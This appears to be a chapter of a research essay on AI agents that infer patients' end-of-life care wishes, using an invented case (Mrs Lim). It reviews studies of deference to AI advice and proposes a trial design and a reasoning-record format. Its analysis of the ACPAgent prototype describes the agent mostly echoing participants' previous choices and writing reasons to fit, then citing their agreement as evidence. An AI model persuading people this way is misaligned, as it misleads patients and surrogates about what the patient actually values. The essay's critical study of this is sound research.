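Sim and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of agent with ACPAgent, a prototype they built on GPT-4o. The 15 participants, aged 41 to 68, watched a short video on advance care planning and read a sheet on resuscitation, including how rarely it succeeds in frail patients. They told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. The five scenarios were a treatable infection, incurable cancer, a harmful last round of chemotherapy, a move to a nursing home and the last weeks of life.

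In each scenario, participants recorded whether they would want resuscitation, and why, before pressing a button to see the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They then reported whether the recommendation matched what they would want. The agent received their choices and comments before the next scenario.

The paper reports that participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but this counts their answers after they had read the agent's reasoning. The choices they made beforehand, which the paper also lists, matched the recommendations in only 56 cases (74.7%). In the other 19, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. Participants accepted 9 of those recommendations and rejected 10.

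The gap of 12 percentage points therefore consists entirely of people who adopted the agent's view after reading its reasons. Sim and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have helped them reflect. That is possible, since a first answer to a hard question may be a poor guide to what somebody wants, and good advice sometimes changes people's minds. But the reasoning could also have merely persuaded people in these nine cases, and the agreement figure can't distinguish reflection from persuasion.

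The list of decisions gives some reason to suspect persuasion. It allows a comparison between the agent and two rules that need no AI.

| Method | Matches with participants' first choices |
|---|---|
| ACPAgent, all five scenarios | 56 of 75 |
| Resuscitate everyone in the first two scenarios and nobody in the last three | 53 of 75 |
| ACPAgent, scenarios two to five | 44 of 60 |
| Repeat the participant's choice from the previous scenario | 43 of 60 |

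The agent did hardly better than either rule. From the second scenario on, its recommendation matched the participant's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. Much of that would be expected from people with steady views, but participants changed their answer between scenarios 17 times, and in 15 of those the agent recommended the old answer. Its prompt included the previous choice, so it may have relied on that choice and written reasons to fit. This is a serious weakness in an agent meant for circumstances the person has not faced before, such as Mrs Lim's.

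One man chose resuscitation in the second scenario, refused it in the third, chose it in the fourth and refused it in the fifth. In each of the last three, the agent recommended what he had chosen in the previous scenario, which was the opposite of his current choice. Each time, he reported that the recommendation matched what he would want. He may have found both options tolerable, or deferred to the agent because he had not heard of advance care planning before that day. It seems unlikely that the agent understood his values better than he did all three times, since each recommendation only repeated his previous answer.

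The sample output in the paper's appendix shows how such reasoning can convince people. The imagined user had chosen time with loved ones, avoiding pain and not being a burden, but GPT-4o's first reason for refusing resuscitation is her wish to preserve her independence. She had never mentioned this wish. The phrase came from the prompt, where it was an example of what people may value. The output also cites her earlier agreement with the agent as a sign of consistency. If an agent persuades someone once and then treats that agreement as evidence, its later conclusions will look better supported than they are.

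Some participants noticed that the agent seldom challenged them. One, who chose resuscitation every time and got the same recommendation every time, called it "very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical. Another said it "just followed what I want". Kenny Choo, who led the work, doesn't regard the 86.7% agreement rate as a measure of success. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, he says that high agreement can mean the system captured someone's values, but it can also reflect acquiescence, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it) or "simply an agreeable model". One participant praised the agent for giving her words for what she felt. Choo sees a risk in this too, because people who adopt a model's phrasing may also adopt a position that came from the model.

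All these readers were judging statements about themselves, so they could check the agent's mistakes against what they wanted. They still accepted nearly half of the recommendations that contradicted what they wanted. Mrs Lim's daughter has no such direct knowledge of her mother's mind. The study doesn't show whether this would make her easier to persuade, or whether she would be harder to persuade because she has known her mother for decades and may hold firm views about her.

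### Clinicians and wrong advice

Researchers have tested clinicians much more thoroughly, though on questions that have medically better and worse answers. Clinicians can follow bad advice even when it comes without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

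In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations to test whether explanations would expose the errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The same paper cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations from a language model increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained significant errors.

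Chanda and colleagues offer the most detailed recent evidence. They studied cited sources, the form of explanation that seems safest for families. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 exam-style questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

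Adoption (64.3%) and resistance (64.6%) were nearly equal overall, but not when the cases were divided by whether the physician thought at least one source supported the answer.

| | No source seemed supportive | At least one source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 92.0% | 34.8% |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the experiment did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its source supportive for that reason. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. It therefore shows that physicians deferred more often when a source seemed supportive, but not how much the apparent support caused them to defer.

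Physicians using CORA became more accurate overall because, in disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 171 times and the physician 48 times. An agent no more accurate than relatives would have no such advantage. If the daughter in the earlier example changed her answers at the physicians' rates, she would make about 15 corrections and 13 new errors among her 40 disagreements when the sources appeared supportive. Without apparent support, she would make about 7 corrections and fewer than 2 new errors, and end up more accurate. Nobody knows whether relatives would behave like dermatologists, but at these rates a page of quotations could look helpful and do little good.

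Mrs Lim's March statement could easily mislead in this way. It is genuine and concerns feeding tubes, but it supports the agent's conclusion only if she no longer knows her family. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves the answer or is merely about the same subject. The agent could state Mrs Lim's condition beside the quotation, where a hurried doctor would see it.

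### A bare answer can make doctors think

Explanations may distract as well as persuade. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which an AI system often gave bad advice. They varied the format of the advice but not the reasons for it. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. An expert panel had already rated every possible treatment.

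Physicians given a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. The rate was 47.9% for those given options to consider, 42.9% for those given options to avoid, and 47.1% for those given no advice. No format was significantly better than no advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the system helped. Physicians can recover from poor advice, though. When the recommendation was poor, those who chose a neighbouring treatment did far better than those who chose something quite different.

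A few physicians wrote that the advice made them reconsider the patient. One felt that somebody was watching and judging the decision. Physicians who saw several options were more likely to complain of confusion, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." This is some reason not to give a doctor only Marchegiani's two columns of evidence, although conflicting treatment recommendations from a machine differ from conflicting statements by a patient. It may also matter that sepsis treatment comes in degrees. A doctor who doubts the agent's reading of Mrs Lim can choose a trial of feeding with a review date, but there is no comparable middle course for resuscitation.

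Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians overall to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports over-reliance in 3 of 11 studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Both conditions are likely at a bedside. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. A provider that only asks staff how far they trust the agent could therefore miss that they are accepting incorrect recommendations.

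### Reasons that readers can check for themselves

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from three experiments with lay people, two using visual puzzles and one using verbal logic questions from a law school admission test (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*).

In the first study, 27 people answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the answer, then was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate, and the worry is that it would do the same to relatives.

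A study using verbal logic questions found the opposite. It showed 80 people answers from a model that was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only the answer accepted 62.5% of the model's correct answers, and found the right answer themselves on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With an explanation written by the model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and readers' overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the model's. Explanations written by human experts helped less. The difference in accuracy is large, though each group had only 20 people. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, and one of them may be a copying mistake.

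A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything readers need to check an argument about it. If an explanation is wrong, they can find the faulty step and reject it. They can't easily do that with a description of shapes or a diagnosis outside their field.

Mrs Lim's daughter can check part of the agent's account of her mother in this way. She can see that a conditional refusal applies only if the condition holds, and that "a few weeks" is not "never". She can't tell from the page whether two years of other remarks pointed the same way, or whether the agent reached its conclusion for the reasons it gave. Explanations might therefore help relatives catch errors in the agent's logic, but not errors in which remarks it chose to cite. No experiment has compared the two kinds of error, but one would be easy to run.

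### How much the wording matters

Two explanations can contain the same facts and push readers toward different conclusions. "She would decline a long-term tube" and "she would be left without tube feeding" describe the same outcome for Mrs Lim, but the second makes it sound like neglect. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* that a model can be factually accurate and still lead people to worse decisions by how it presents the facts.

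In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered medical licensing questions, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong, ranging from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

When participants explained why they had changed their minds, the most common reason, in 58.9% of the accounts that the researchers classified, was deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source. One participant abandoned a correct answer because a single phrase about the cell cycle seemed to point elsewhere. On another question, about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, a participant gave up the right answer after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. In 19 cases, people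 changed to a different, incorrect answer even though the model's answer was correct.

The analyses changed people's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to wording, because nobody in it read the same information in neutral language. Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate wording by fixing the information and having a language model play two readers, one rational and one prone to human biases. For GPT-5.1, the two simulated readers were almost equally accurate (92.3% and 91.9%). For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they were further apart (80.1% and 74.0%). So wording may matter little with the best models, at least on exam questions, though a language model told to be biased is a doubtful stand-in for a frightened relative. Exam questions also have right answers that a careful reader can check an explanation against. The daughter has less to check against when the question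 is whether her mother would find life with a tube bearable, so I expect tone to matter more there.

### The missing trial with relatives

None of these experiments used relatives as readers or asked anyone to judge an agent's account of another person's values. Surrogates have told interviewers what they think of preference predictors, but those interviews didn't test whether they could spot a wrong prediction about a relative. A trial could test this if the people whose preferences were predicted could still speak for themselves.

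Each participant would talk to an agent for some months and then privately answer questions about care scenarios involving feeding tubes, nursing homes and resuscitation. They would answer before seeing the agent's conclusions, because answers can shift quickly afterwards, as they did among the ACPAgent participants. They would answer again a few weeks later. Where a participant's two answers differed, the researchers would have no firm standard to score against and should report those scenarios separately.

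A relative, ideally the one who would act as surrogate, would first predict the person's answers alone. There is some evidence that this step itself protects people. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Relatives would then see the agent's reading of each scenario in one of four versions, chosen at random, and predict again.

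| What the relative sees | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| The conclusion alone | How far relatives defer to the agent without reasons |
| The conclusion with the agent's written reasons | Whether reasons improve judgement or only increase deference |
| The same reasons in flat, neutral sentences | How much of the effect comes from wording |
| The conclusion with the record, including statements against it and known gaps | Whether access to the evidence helps relatives catch errors |

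Some of the readings in the trial must be wrong. The agent's natural mistakes are the best to use because they resemble what a family would meet, but there may be too few of them. Researchers could add others by dropping a condition, using a statement that the person had since withdrawn, or leaving out the remarks on one side. The trial could also test whether relatives more easily catch mistakes of logic, such as a dropped condition, or mistakes of selection, such as omitted remarks. Researchers would need to tell participants beforehand that some readings were false, and show them the person's real answers at the end.

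The study would mainly measure how often relatives in each group adopt the agent's reading when it matches the person's own answers, and how often they resist it when it doesn't. If the record raised both rates, it would be helping relatives judge the agent. If it raised adoption but lowered resistance, it would mostly be persuading them. Researchers should also ask relatives what they would want for themselves, to see whether they resist the agent mainly when it contradicts their own wishes.

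Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 65% to 50%, each group needs about 167 decisions in which the relative was right and the agent was wrong. If those make up a fifth of all decisions, as in the earlier example, each group needs about 835 decisions in total, or 84 relatives answering ten scenarios each. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Planting more errors would reduce the number of relatives needed, but relatives who keep meeting mistakes will grow warier than a family that sees a single reading.

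Doctors who had never met the person could read the same material as the relatives. Comparing the two groups would show whether knowing the person helps readers catch the agent's errors or only makes them more confident.

Even a good trial would be calmer than the real decision. The relatives would be rested, nobody would be dying, and they could ask the person about it afterwards. If they couldn't recognise a wrong reading in those conditions, a hospital would have little reason to expect them to do so at the bedside. A good result would be harder to apply there, because exhausted relatives who feel guilty might be much more willing to accept a ready answer.

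## What should a reasoning record contain?

Mrs Lim's daughter needs more than a page of quotations to judge the agent's reading. If she asks the hospital for the agent's reasoning, she might receive a technical log, the model's chain of thought, or a record designed for people to read. Each leaves out something she or an investigator may need.

### A log, a chain of thought and a readable record

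Whenever the agent runs, software automatically writes a technical log of the time, the model version, the full prompt, any passages a search returned, and the output. An investigator can use the log to rerun the agent and test what happens without a particular statement. But it has no explanation of what the agent took Mrs Lim to value, and two years of it could fill thousands of pages.

The chain of thought might show that the model noticed the January message and disregarded it. But it may omit what most influenced the model's conclusion, and another run may give different reasons.

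A readable record contains selected evidence and the agent's interpretation of it, in a form people can correct. If the model writes the record, it can be well organized but wrong, so each claim needs a link to the log.

The resuscitation prototype ACPAgent shows why the record needs a log of what the model was given. In the prompt they print, Sim and colleagues tell the model that it has long-term memory and should reason cumulatively. Yet they told participants that the system considered only the most recent round of answers. A model with that prompt could easily write "you have consistently valued comfort" after seeing one round, and readers could learn only from the log that it had seen no more than that.

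### What care documents already record

Hospitals already use forms that record a patient's values alongside a decision. The most widely used emergency care plan in the UK is ReSPECT, which a clinician completes after talking with the patient or, if the patient lacks capacity, with someone close to them. Resuscitation Council UK's *Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment* (2023) has questions about what the person most values and what they most fear or wish to avoid, and a scale running from living as long as possible to quality of life and comfort. The clinician then recommends treatments, gives reasons, and records the person's capacity, who took part and the dates of any reviews.

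A best-interests record explains a decision that others made for a person without capacity. In England and Wales, the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act 2005 asks staff to record how they reached the decision, their reasons, whom they consulted and which factors they considered. An agent's record could include most of this. However, neither the code nor the best-interests record has a place for the steps between a person's remark and someone else's interpretation of it.

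The section for a person's preferences is also often incomplete on ReSPECT forms. *Are completed ReSPECT plans facilitating person-centred care?* (Huxley, Eli and colleagues, 2024) examined 141 plans from 11 general practices in England. Only 57% had any text about the person's preferences, and 28% had neither text nor a mark on the scale. Preferences were written on 26% of plans that used the newer version of the form, compared with 69% of those that used the older one. Resuscitation Council UK (2020) had introduced the newer version as more patient-centred, with "more prompts for explicit clinical reasoning". Only 39 of the plans used it, so the redesign may not be the cause of the difference, but better prompts don't guarantee that a form will be filled in well.

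Some clinicians also mixed the patient's wishes with their own advice. In 14 plans, the preferences section contained what looked like clinical recommendations, and in seven the preferences and recommendations sections had identical wording. A reader of those seven can't tell whether the patient asked for comfort or the doctor advised it. When the patient lacked capacity, 58 of 59 plans recorded that someone close to the patient had been involved, but only 25 gave that person's name and role. For Mrs Lim, "family consulted" could mean her daughter or her son, who disagree.

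*Planning for end of life in the past and present* makes a related criticism of the ReSPECT form. Parts of it use "my" and "me", as if the patient were writing, but only a clinician has to sign. If a dispute arises later, there may be no proof that anyone else took part.

A conclusion without its reasons can also mislead people who follow it. Eli, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 73 patients, relatives, clinicians and care home staff for *Using the Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment (ReSPECT)*. Care home staff described paramedics and doctors applying recommendations literally in unforeseen situations. One GP said paramedics had assumed a patient was dying because her form advised against admitting her to hospital without first talking to her relatives. Eli and colleagues suggest recording values in more detail so that a stranger can interpret the recommendation.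 A tick on a scale between long life and comfort would not convey, for example, that one interviewee might have accepted treatment that gave a week or two of consciousness to settle financial matters, but probably not treatment that only prolonged life without awareness.

### The question and the evidence

The record should start with the exact decision, because the same evidence can support different answers to slightly different questions. For example, "Would she want a feeding tube?" could mean either a few weeks of feeding or feeding for life. This entry should list the options, how long each would last, and any alternatives the agent did not consider.

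To answer the daughter's first question, whether this is what her mother said, the record needs the exact words and their speaker, listener, date and source. Marchegiani would attach most of these details to each passage her retriever finds. It would also help to record what the person was replying to and whether she was deciding something, thinking aloud or joking. A passing remark may not be an act of self-determination in the way a written directive is, so readers would want to know whether Mrs Lim meant her words as an instruction.

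They would also want to know what she understood about the treatment. In *PreCare*, a study of advance care planning teams in Taiwan, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) report that many people regard a nasogastric tube, which reaches the stomach through the nose, as routine, although it is extremely uncomfortable. Tube feeding for a few weeks usually goes through the nose, so Mrs Lim's acceptance in November means less if nobody had described the tube to her. Similarly, one participant in Sim and colleagues' workshops said she would accept resuscitation if she assumed she would return to normal, but refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died.

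Each statement also needs a note of the person's state at the time. The agent can record whether a clinician assessed her capacity, and facts such as an infection, a new medicine or a death in the family, but it should not judge her capacity itself. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues that recently bereaved people may sign a directive before they fully understand what they want. The record should distinguish "nobody assessed her capacity" from "she had capacity", even though the law in England and Wales presumes that an adult has capacity unless somebody shows otherwise.

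Software can store these origins in a standard form such as PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes entities, such as a message or a conclusion; activities, such as a conversation or a run of the model; and agents, meaning whoever or whatever bears responsibility. Mrs Lim, her son, the hospital and the AI system are all agents in this sense. Standard links connect the three types, so a program can trace a conclusion back to the run that generated it, the statements the run used, and the person who made each statement. PROV also distinguishes quotations from revisions, which helps a record keep Mrs Lim's words separate from successive interpretations of them.

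PROV does not measure how much a message mattered or whether the inference from it was sensible. Designers would also have to add their own fields for capacity and for the listener. If the software writes "derived from the March statement" only because the model's rationale cites that statement, the link will look official even if the model did not use the statement to reach its conclusion.

### From a remark to a value, and from a value to a treatment

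An agent that goes beyond quotation has to name the value it sees in a remark. Berry, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *It's good to know you're not a stranger every time*, use six categories that came from home interviews with people who had several chronic conditions:

- activities, such as gardening or reading
- abilities, such as mental sharpness or vision
- principles, such as faith or self-reliance
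- relationships, such as family and friends
- emotions, including bodily feelings such as relief from pain
- possessions, such as photographs or musical instruments

This is much broader than the usual meaning of "values" in health research, which is often just a preference among treatments. Berry and colleagues cite a review of 98 tools for clarifying patients' values, in which 61% offered preset options and 91% did not encourage people to revisit the question and revise their answers. Patients often don't mention their values to clinicians. One man could no longer work in his woodshop, which he had valued for decades, but told his doctors only about his fatigue and depression. An agent that read his medical records would not learn about the woodshop.

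The categories can also expose an ambiguity. When Mrs Lim said "if I no longer know my family", she may have been thinking of a relationship (being with her children) or an ability (having a clear mind). Suppose she smiles at her daughter after the stroke but can't identify her. On the first reading she may still have what she valued, and on the second she may have lost it. The agent should record both readings unless other evidence favours one. The categories won't show which value mattered most to her, and an empty category may only mean that nobody asked her about it.

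The record should include a separate entry explaining how the agent got from a value to a treatment, because a person's choice may not reveal the reason for it. A widowed mother in Sim and colleagues' workshops chose resuscitation in most scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her family to know that somebody had tried. An agent that stored only her choices might infer that she wanted to live as long as possible and then recommend months on a ventilator, which her reason doesn't support.

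Mrs Lim's refusal of a long-term tube depends on two premises, that she will not know her family and that the tube would only prolong that state. If the record lists them separately, a doctor who expects her to improve can dispute the second without disputing what she valued.

The record should present conflicting evidence beside the conclusion and explain why the agent gave it the weight it did. The agent gave the January message little weight because it names no treatment. That omission makes the message vague, but it is a poor reason to think she did not mean it. If the record includes the agent's reason, her son can raise this objection.

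The record should also show which parts of the reading came from the person and which came from other sources, including patterns among similar people, the model's defaults and examples in the prompt. The agent can't reliably identify these sources by describing its own reasoning, so staff should fill in this entry using the results of removal tests.

### What may change the record, and who may change it

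Sim and colleagues end with three proposals for such systems. Designers should state which inputs can trigger an update and who is authorised to supply them. They should also explain what the agent cannot know. Finally, the system should log its reasons for major changes so that surrogates and clinicians can question and audit its recommendations. The proposals come from workshops with 15 people and address real weaknesses in the prototype, but nobody has yet tested whether they make such an agent more reliable.

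For Mrs Lim, the rules on inputs could look like this.

| Input | Who may supply it | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| A statement or correction of her own | Mrs Lim, while she has capacity for the decision | Any entry about her values, and the conclusion |
| A conversation that somebody remembers | A relative, by name | Adds evidence marked as reported, and may affect the conclusion |
| Diagnosis and prognosis | Her doctor | Whether a condition that she set now applies |
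| What she does now | A nurse, care assistant or relative, by name | Whether a condition applies, and evidence of her present wishes |
| A new version of the model | The supplier | Nothing until staff have rerun the old evidence and compared the results |

Nobody may alter the person's own words, and after she loses capacity others can only add to the evidence. This gives some protection against a relative who wants to rewrite what she said, but not against one who invents a conversation. Naming whoever added each entry at least lets others ask them about it.

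The second recommendation responds to participants' requests for forecasts of their own pain, the cost to their families and how long their savings would last, much of which nobody can know. Sim and colleagues warn against letting an agent become a "fortune teller". A record should therefore state which unknowns somebody could still resolve, such as what Mrs Lim's son asked her in January, and which will remain unknown.

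The record should also include the basis for the agent's confidence, what would change its conclusion, and which version of the system produced it. Without the version, an investigator who reruns the system on the same evidence can't tell whether a different answer comes from a mistake or a newer model.

Finally, the record should show who has confirmed, corrected or disputed each interpretation, and when. ACPAgent had no such feature. Participants could change their preferences and comment on a recommendation, but they could not edit the reasoning behind it. One participant, who had seen the agent recommend resuscitation after she refused it, said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. She also wanted another person to see that she had gone through the process, so a record might name a witness when the person confirms something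 important.

### The record for Mrs Lim

The completed record below is invented, like the rest of her case. E1 to E3 are her three statements.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Mrs Lim would accept tube feeding (a) for a few weeks, to see whether she recovers, or (b) for months or years. The agent did not consider careful feeding by hand. |
| Evidence | E1: she would refuse a feeding tube "if I no longer know my family". E2: she would accept "a few weeks" of tube feeding if recovery was expected. E3: "do everything". |
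| Provenance | E1: said to the agent, March 2025. E2: said to the agent, November 2025. Full conversations attached for both. E3: written to her son, January 2026. The agent has this message but not those before it. |
| Her state and capacity | No clinician assessed her capacity on any of these dates. She seemed clear in E1 and E2. Her health when she wrote E3 is unknown. |
| What she knew | No sign that anyone had described what tube feeding is like. |
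| Values inferred | E1: relationships (being with people she knows) or abilities (a clear mind). She did not say which. E2: she would accept a burden for a limited time in return for recovery. |
| From value to treatment | A short trial could lead to recovery. A long-term tube would prolong a life in which she did not know her family, if doctors expect that to last. |
| Conflicting evidence | E3 may mean that she wanted every treatment. The agent gave it little weight because it names none. She may have changed her mind, been reassuring her son, or been writing about something else. |
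| Population patterns | Without her age and religion, the estimate that she would decline a long-term tube falls from 80% to 55%. Nobody has tested the two separately. |
| Confidence and its basis | 80% is the average of 30 runs. Nobody has checked how often such estimates are right. |
| What the agent cannot know | Her prognosis and whether she knows her family (others can find out). What she would want if she knew her family but could never eat normally again (she never said). |
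| What would change the conclusion | Evidence that E3 was about severe strokes. If she knows her family, E1 no longer supports refusing a long-term tube. |
| System version | Model, prompt and settings, with a link to the log of each run. |
| Confirmed or corrected | Mrs Lim: confirmed no interpretation. Daughter: has checked E1 and E2 against the conversations. Son: disputes the weight given to E3. |
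| History | Version 1, March 2025. Version 2, November 2025. January 2026: E3 added, no change to the conclusion. Version 3, after the stroke. |

Many of the table's entries record what nobody knows or did, and these may be the most useful. If the entry for capacity were blank, the doctor would have to guess whether somebody had assessed Mrs Lim and found nothing wrong. The table also shows that everyone agrees she wrote the message and that her son's objection is about how much weight to give it, so he and his sister need not argue about whether she wrote it.

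It isn't obvious whether the agent should give more weight to what she told it or to what she told her son. People often speak differently to a child who is worried about them, which is a reason to favour her answers to the agent. But she may have been more honest with her son than with software, and his message is the most recent. The agent can't settle this by counting two statements against one. The rest of the January exchange might settle it. Her son should supply all of it, because he has a view about the outcome and one selected line could mislead.

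The last row records a message the agent received in January that seemed to contradict its conclusion. Mrs Lim could still have explained the message, but the agent kept its conclusion without asking her. A sensible rule would be for the agent to ask the person before interpreting new evidence that conflicts with an important entry, if the person still has capacity.

### An update from November 2025

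The entry for version 2 might read:

> **Version 2, November 2025**
> **Previous conclusion:** She would decline a feeding tube.
> **New conclusion:** She would decline a long-term tube if she no longer knew her family. She would accept a few weeks of tube feeding if recovery was expected.
> **What prompted the change:** Her statement in today's conversation (E2).
> **Reason:** E2 concerns a limited treatment with a chance of recovery. It does not withdraw E1. This version also restores the condition in E1 that Version 1 left out.
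> **Confirmed by:** Nobody. The agent did not ask her.

The version history shows the daughter that for eight months the agent treated her mother's conditional refusal as a general one. If the software had overwritten version 1, the agent would appear to have interpreted her mother's wishes correctly from the start. The history is one of the few places where the daughter can learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, and she might reasonably check whether it has dropped conditions elsewhere.

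The history should also show who was present when a view changed. Hsu and colleagues report a case in which a patient said nothing during a consultation and chose to receive every treatment, which shocked the relatives who were there. The relatives kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the patient wished to die with dignity, and the patient then had to sign a new decision. The relatives probably prevented a serious mistake. But the same events could have occurred if relatives had worn a patient down, and a reader could not tell which had happened from the second signature alone.

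Not every change needs an entry like this. Nine of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops revised at least one preference within a single session, mostly their goals of care or the pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. One lowered both the pain and cost ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about a move to a nursing home. A log that explained every change would soon be unreadable. The agent could store every change but write a reason only when a conclusion changes, a condition appears or disappears, or the person withdraws something she said.

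The record should keep a separate history of changes to the software. If the supplier installs a new model and the estimate for Mrs Lim falls from 80% to 60% with no new evidence, readers who see only the estimates might well conclude that she has changed her mind, when only the software has changed.

### What a record costs

Mrs Lim's record is already long, although it covers only one decision and three statements. A real record might draw on dozens of statements. Readers have little patience for that much text. ACPAgent's prompt asked the model to stay under 300 words, and one participant still called the result a "huge wall of text".

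The people who designed ReSPECT had the same concern. *Resuscitation policy should focus on the patient, not the decision* describes their aim of keeping documentation to a single sheet of paper, or its digital equivalent, that staff could use in an emergency. Staff should summarise on the form and put the detail in the health record, according to the *ReSPECT Guide for Clinicians Completing the Form*. This works in a hospital, where staff have both, but Huxley and colleagues point out that a clinician attending an emergency in the community may be unable to open the GP's record. The short summary for each reader therefore has to include any condition that could reverse the conclusion.

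Staff may not have time to review every record in full. *Patient and relative experiences of the ReSPECT process in the community* reports that some ReSPECT conversations in hospital did not take place, partly because of time constraints. Clinicians also told Eli and colleagues that they did not review plans regularly, mainly for the same reason. A care home with 60 residents that spent half an hour on each record every three months would need 120 hours a year. The software can fill in dates, sources and versions automatically, leaving staff to check whether the context changes a quotation, whether the treatment follows from the value, and whether anybody disagrees. Checking those three things well for the few decisions likely to arise would probably be better than skimming every field for everyone.

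Detailed fields can also create false precision. A box labelled "value inferred" is likely to be filled in even when the only evidence is one remark the person made while tired, and a tidy category makes the answer look like a finding. One of Sim and colleagues' participants wanted the agent to show something like 60% yes and 40% no, which he found less judgmental than a flat answer. His complaint about flat answers is fair, but such agents do not yet have a basis for the percentages. The software should accept "not enough evidence" in any field, and should not rate a record more highly for having more fields filled in.

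The most serious drawback of a record is that it can hold a person to something she no longer believes. Another participant wanted the agent to be a "buddy" that would keep up with her as her priorities changed with age. But she also worried about an agent that kept learning, and preferred the stability of a signed legal document. Both wishes are reasonable, and a record can partly meet them by keeping old statements intact and showing when she last confirmed each one, so that anyone reading a five-year-old refusal can see its age.

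Somebody also has to prompt the review. Resuscitation Council UK tells clinicians to review a ReSPECT plan with the person whenever their condition changes or they move to a new care setting. But the clinicians Eli and colleagues interviewed often waited for the patient to ask, although some patients did not know they could. An agent could easily suggest a review after a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or a death in the family.

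Mrs Lim can no longer answer such a question, but her record should stay open to new entries. If she turns her head away each time a nurse prepares the tube, the nurse should be able to record that the same evening, under the nurse's own name, along with anything else the nurse noticed, such as whether Mrs Lim seemed to be in pain. The entry would add evidence about Mrs Lim now without changing her March statement.

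## Who may see the record, and what may be withheld?

A nurse who opens Mrs Lim's record to add an entry could also read two years of her private conversations, and so could her children. Quotations are the easiest part of the record for relatives to check, but they also reveal the most. A summary such as "she valued her independence" reveals little, though her son cannot check it without reading the conversation behind it, which might also include her opinion of his marriage.

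### What quotations give away

Marchegiani accepts that her retriever, which finds and quotes the patient's own words, is worse for privacy than a fine-tuned model. A search for a patient's views on life support could reveal her sexual orientation, her religion or an affair to relatives from whom she had hidden it. If a fine-tuned model were used, its output might only suggest the affair, whereas a dated quotation linked to the original would confirm it. Much of the material is conversation, so it also exposes other people.

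She discusses two remedies. The first is to let people choose in advance which sources the system may search, although she expects this to run into many of the same practical problems as advance directives. Choosing by source is also crude, because the chat in which a woman told a friend her views on life support may be the one in which she mentioned the affair. The second is to have an impartial person, bound by confidentiality, read the results before the family does. This seems better, since a reader can separate a remark about ventilators from a confession in the next line. But a stranger may not see that a remark is relevant. If Mrs Lim had written that she didn't want to end up like her aunt, only her family would know that the aunt had spent six years on a feeding tube.

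Earp and colleagues respond to similar worries about the P4 by arguing that a patient's right to privacy includes the right to share her data, so ideally she gives permission while she has capacity. If she didn't, a surrogate could consent for her, or the system could use only what she had posted publicly, which would probably make it less accurate. They add that a hospital could run an open-source model on its own computers, so no personal data would have to leave the hospital.

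Running the model locally would keep Mrs Lim's messages from the supplier but not from her children, whom she is more likely to have kept things from. If her daughter consents on her behalf to a search of those messages, the daughter may be giving herself permission to read them. Public posts avoid both problems, but critics of the P4 say that people often post a curated version of themselves.

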